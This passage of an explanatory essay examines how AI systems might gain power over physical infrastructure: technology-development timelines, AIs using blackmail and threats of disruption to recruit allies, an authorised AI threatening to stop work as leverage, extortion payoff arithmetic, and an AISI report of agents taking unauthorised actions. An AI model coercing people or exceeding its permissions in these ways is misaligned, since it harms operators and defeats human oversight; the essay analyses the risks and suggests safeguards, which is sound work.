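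Karnofsky's scenario includes AIs developing advanced weapons. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but seldom about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. The research group thinks automating AI research could plausibly improve AI very quickly, but it is much less sure that many brilliant AIs could then produce something like molecular nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, within a couple of years.

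Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AIs can do and which physical equipment they control, and estimating how long development would take. For example, suppose a new machine needs 30 rounds of design and testing, each with two days of thinking and ten days of making, shipping and measuring. The project would take 360 days, or 300 if AI reduced the thinking time to zero. If better designs also cut the number of rounds to ten, it would take 100 days, with most of the time saved coming from the reduction in experiments.

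Such estimates have sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful examples. It also knows of only one public estimate of the kind it wants. Damon Binder calculates in that estimate that an economy with plentiful robot labour could double a simple solar power system in weeks. His result depends heavily on the robots, so an assessor can't use it to judge how fast today's equipment could expand.

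### Turning disruption into influence

An AI that could only disrupt might still get things built by threatening people who can build. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could use blackmail and other threats to recruit allies, including political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs. Once the AIs had enough destructive power, people might also hesitate to attack their headquarters, as they do with many small countries.

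Criminals already make money from disruption. In May 2021, intruders locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, and demanded a ransom. They aren't known to have reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution. It paid about $4.4 million, and the US government later recovered roughly half. An extortionist could spend such money on parts and labour, ordering as a customer what stolen access to a plant couldn't provide.

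The value of a threat depends on what the victim expects to happen after paying as well as after refusing. Suppose a stoppage would cost a company *L*, and the company thinks its probability is *r* if it refuses and *c* if it complies. It should pay at most

(*r* − *c*) × *L*.

If a week's stoppage costs $10 million, *r* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, the operator should pay at most $4 million. If staff could restart by hand after one day, the loss *L* would fall to about $1.4 million and the maximum payment to less than $0.6 million. Practising manual operation therefore shortens outages and reduces an extortionist's influence.

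Threats to disrupt a plant also have a practical weakness, because an attacker who proves they can stop it gives the owner a reason to find and remove their access. An AI with an authorised role could instead threaten to stop working, since the owner might depend on it for normal operation. The strength of that threat would depend on whether people could still run the plant without it.

Money is also easier to extort than a long construction project. A company can make a payment in minutes, but building a factory takes years of cooperation from people who may go to the police, work slowly, or quietly make mistakes. Past extortion is therefore fairly good evidence that an AI could obtain money through disruption, but much weaker evidence that it could force people to work for it.

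### Accidents with legitimate access

An AI system can stop equipment accidentally. Ramesh reports in *A misconfigured AI could trigger infrastructure collapse* that the consultancy Gartner predicts a misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The short article gives no probability or method and doesn't explain how large a shutdown would count, so the prediction is best treated as a guess.

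The underlying risk is still real, because badly chosen settings on ordinary automatic equipment contributed to the Iberian blackout without any AI, and AI agents sometimes go beyond their instructions. In July 2026, AISI gave agents a cybersecurity exercise with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The exercise didn't involve industrial equipment and its conditions were deliberately permissive, so 8% isn't an estimate of how often an AI would misuse an industrial plant.

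Even a very low error rate can matter when software sends a lot of commands. Suppose an AI system adjusts 1,000 pumps once an hour, or 8.76 million times a year. If one command in a million is harmful, the system will send about nine harmful commands a year. Staff could probably deal with nine mistakes spread over the year. But if the system misjudges an unusual event, such as a flood or a power cut, in the same way at every site, it could send all the harmful commands on the same day.

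Owners can reduce this risk by letting the system control only a few pumps at first, and by limiting its commands with equipment that its account can't reconfigure. They can also keep a few sites on their old controls so that one mistake can't affect every pump.
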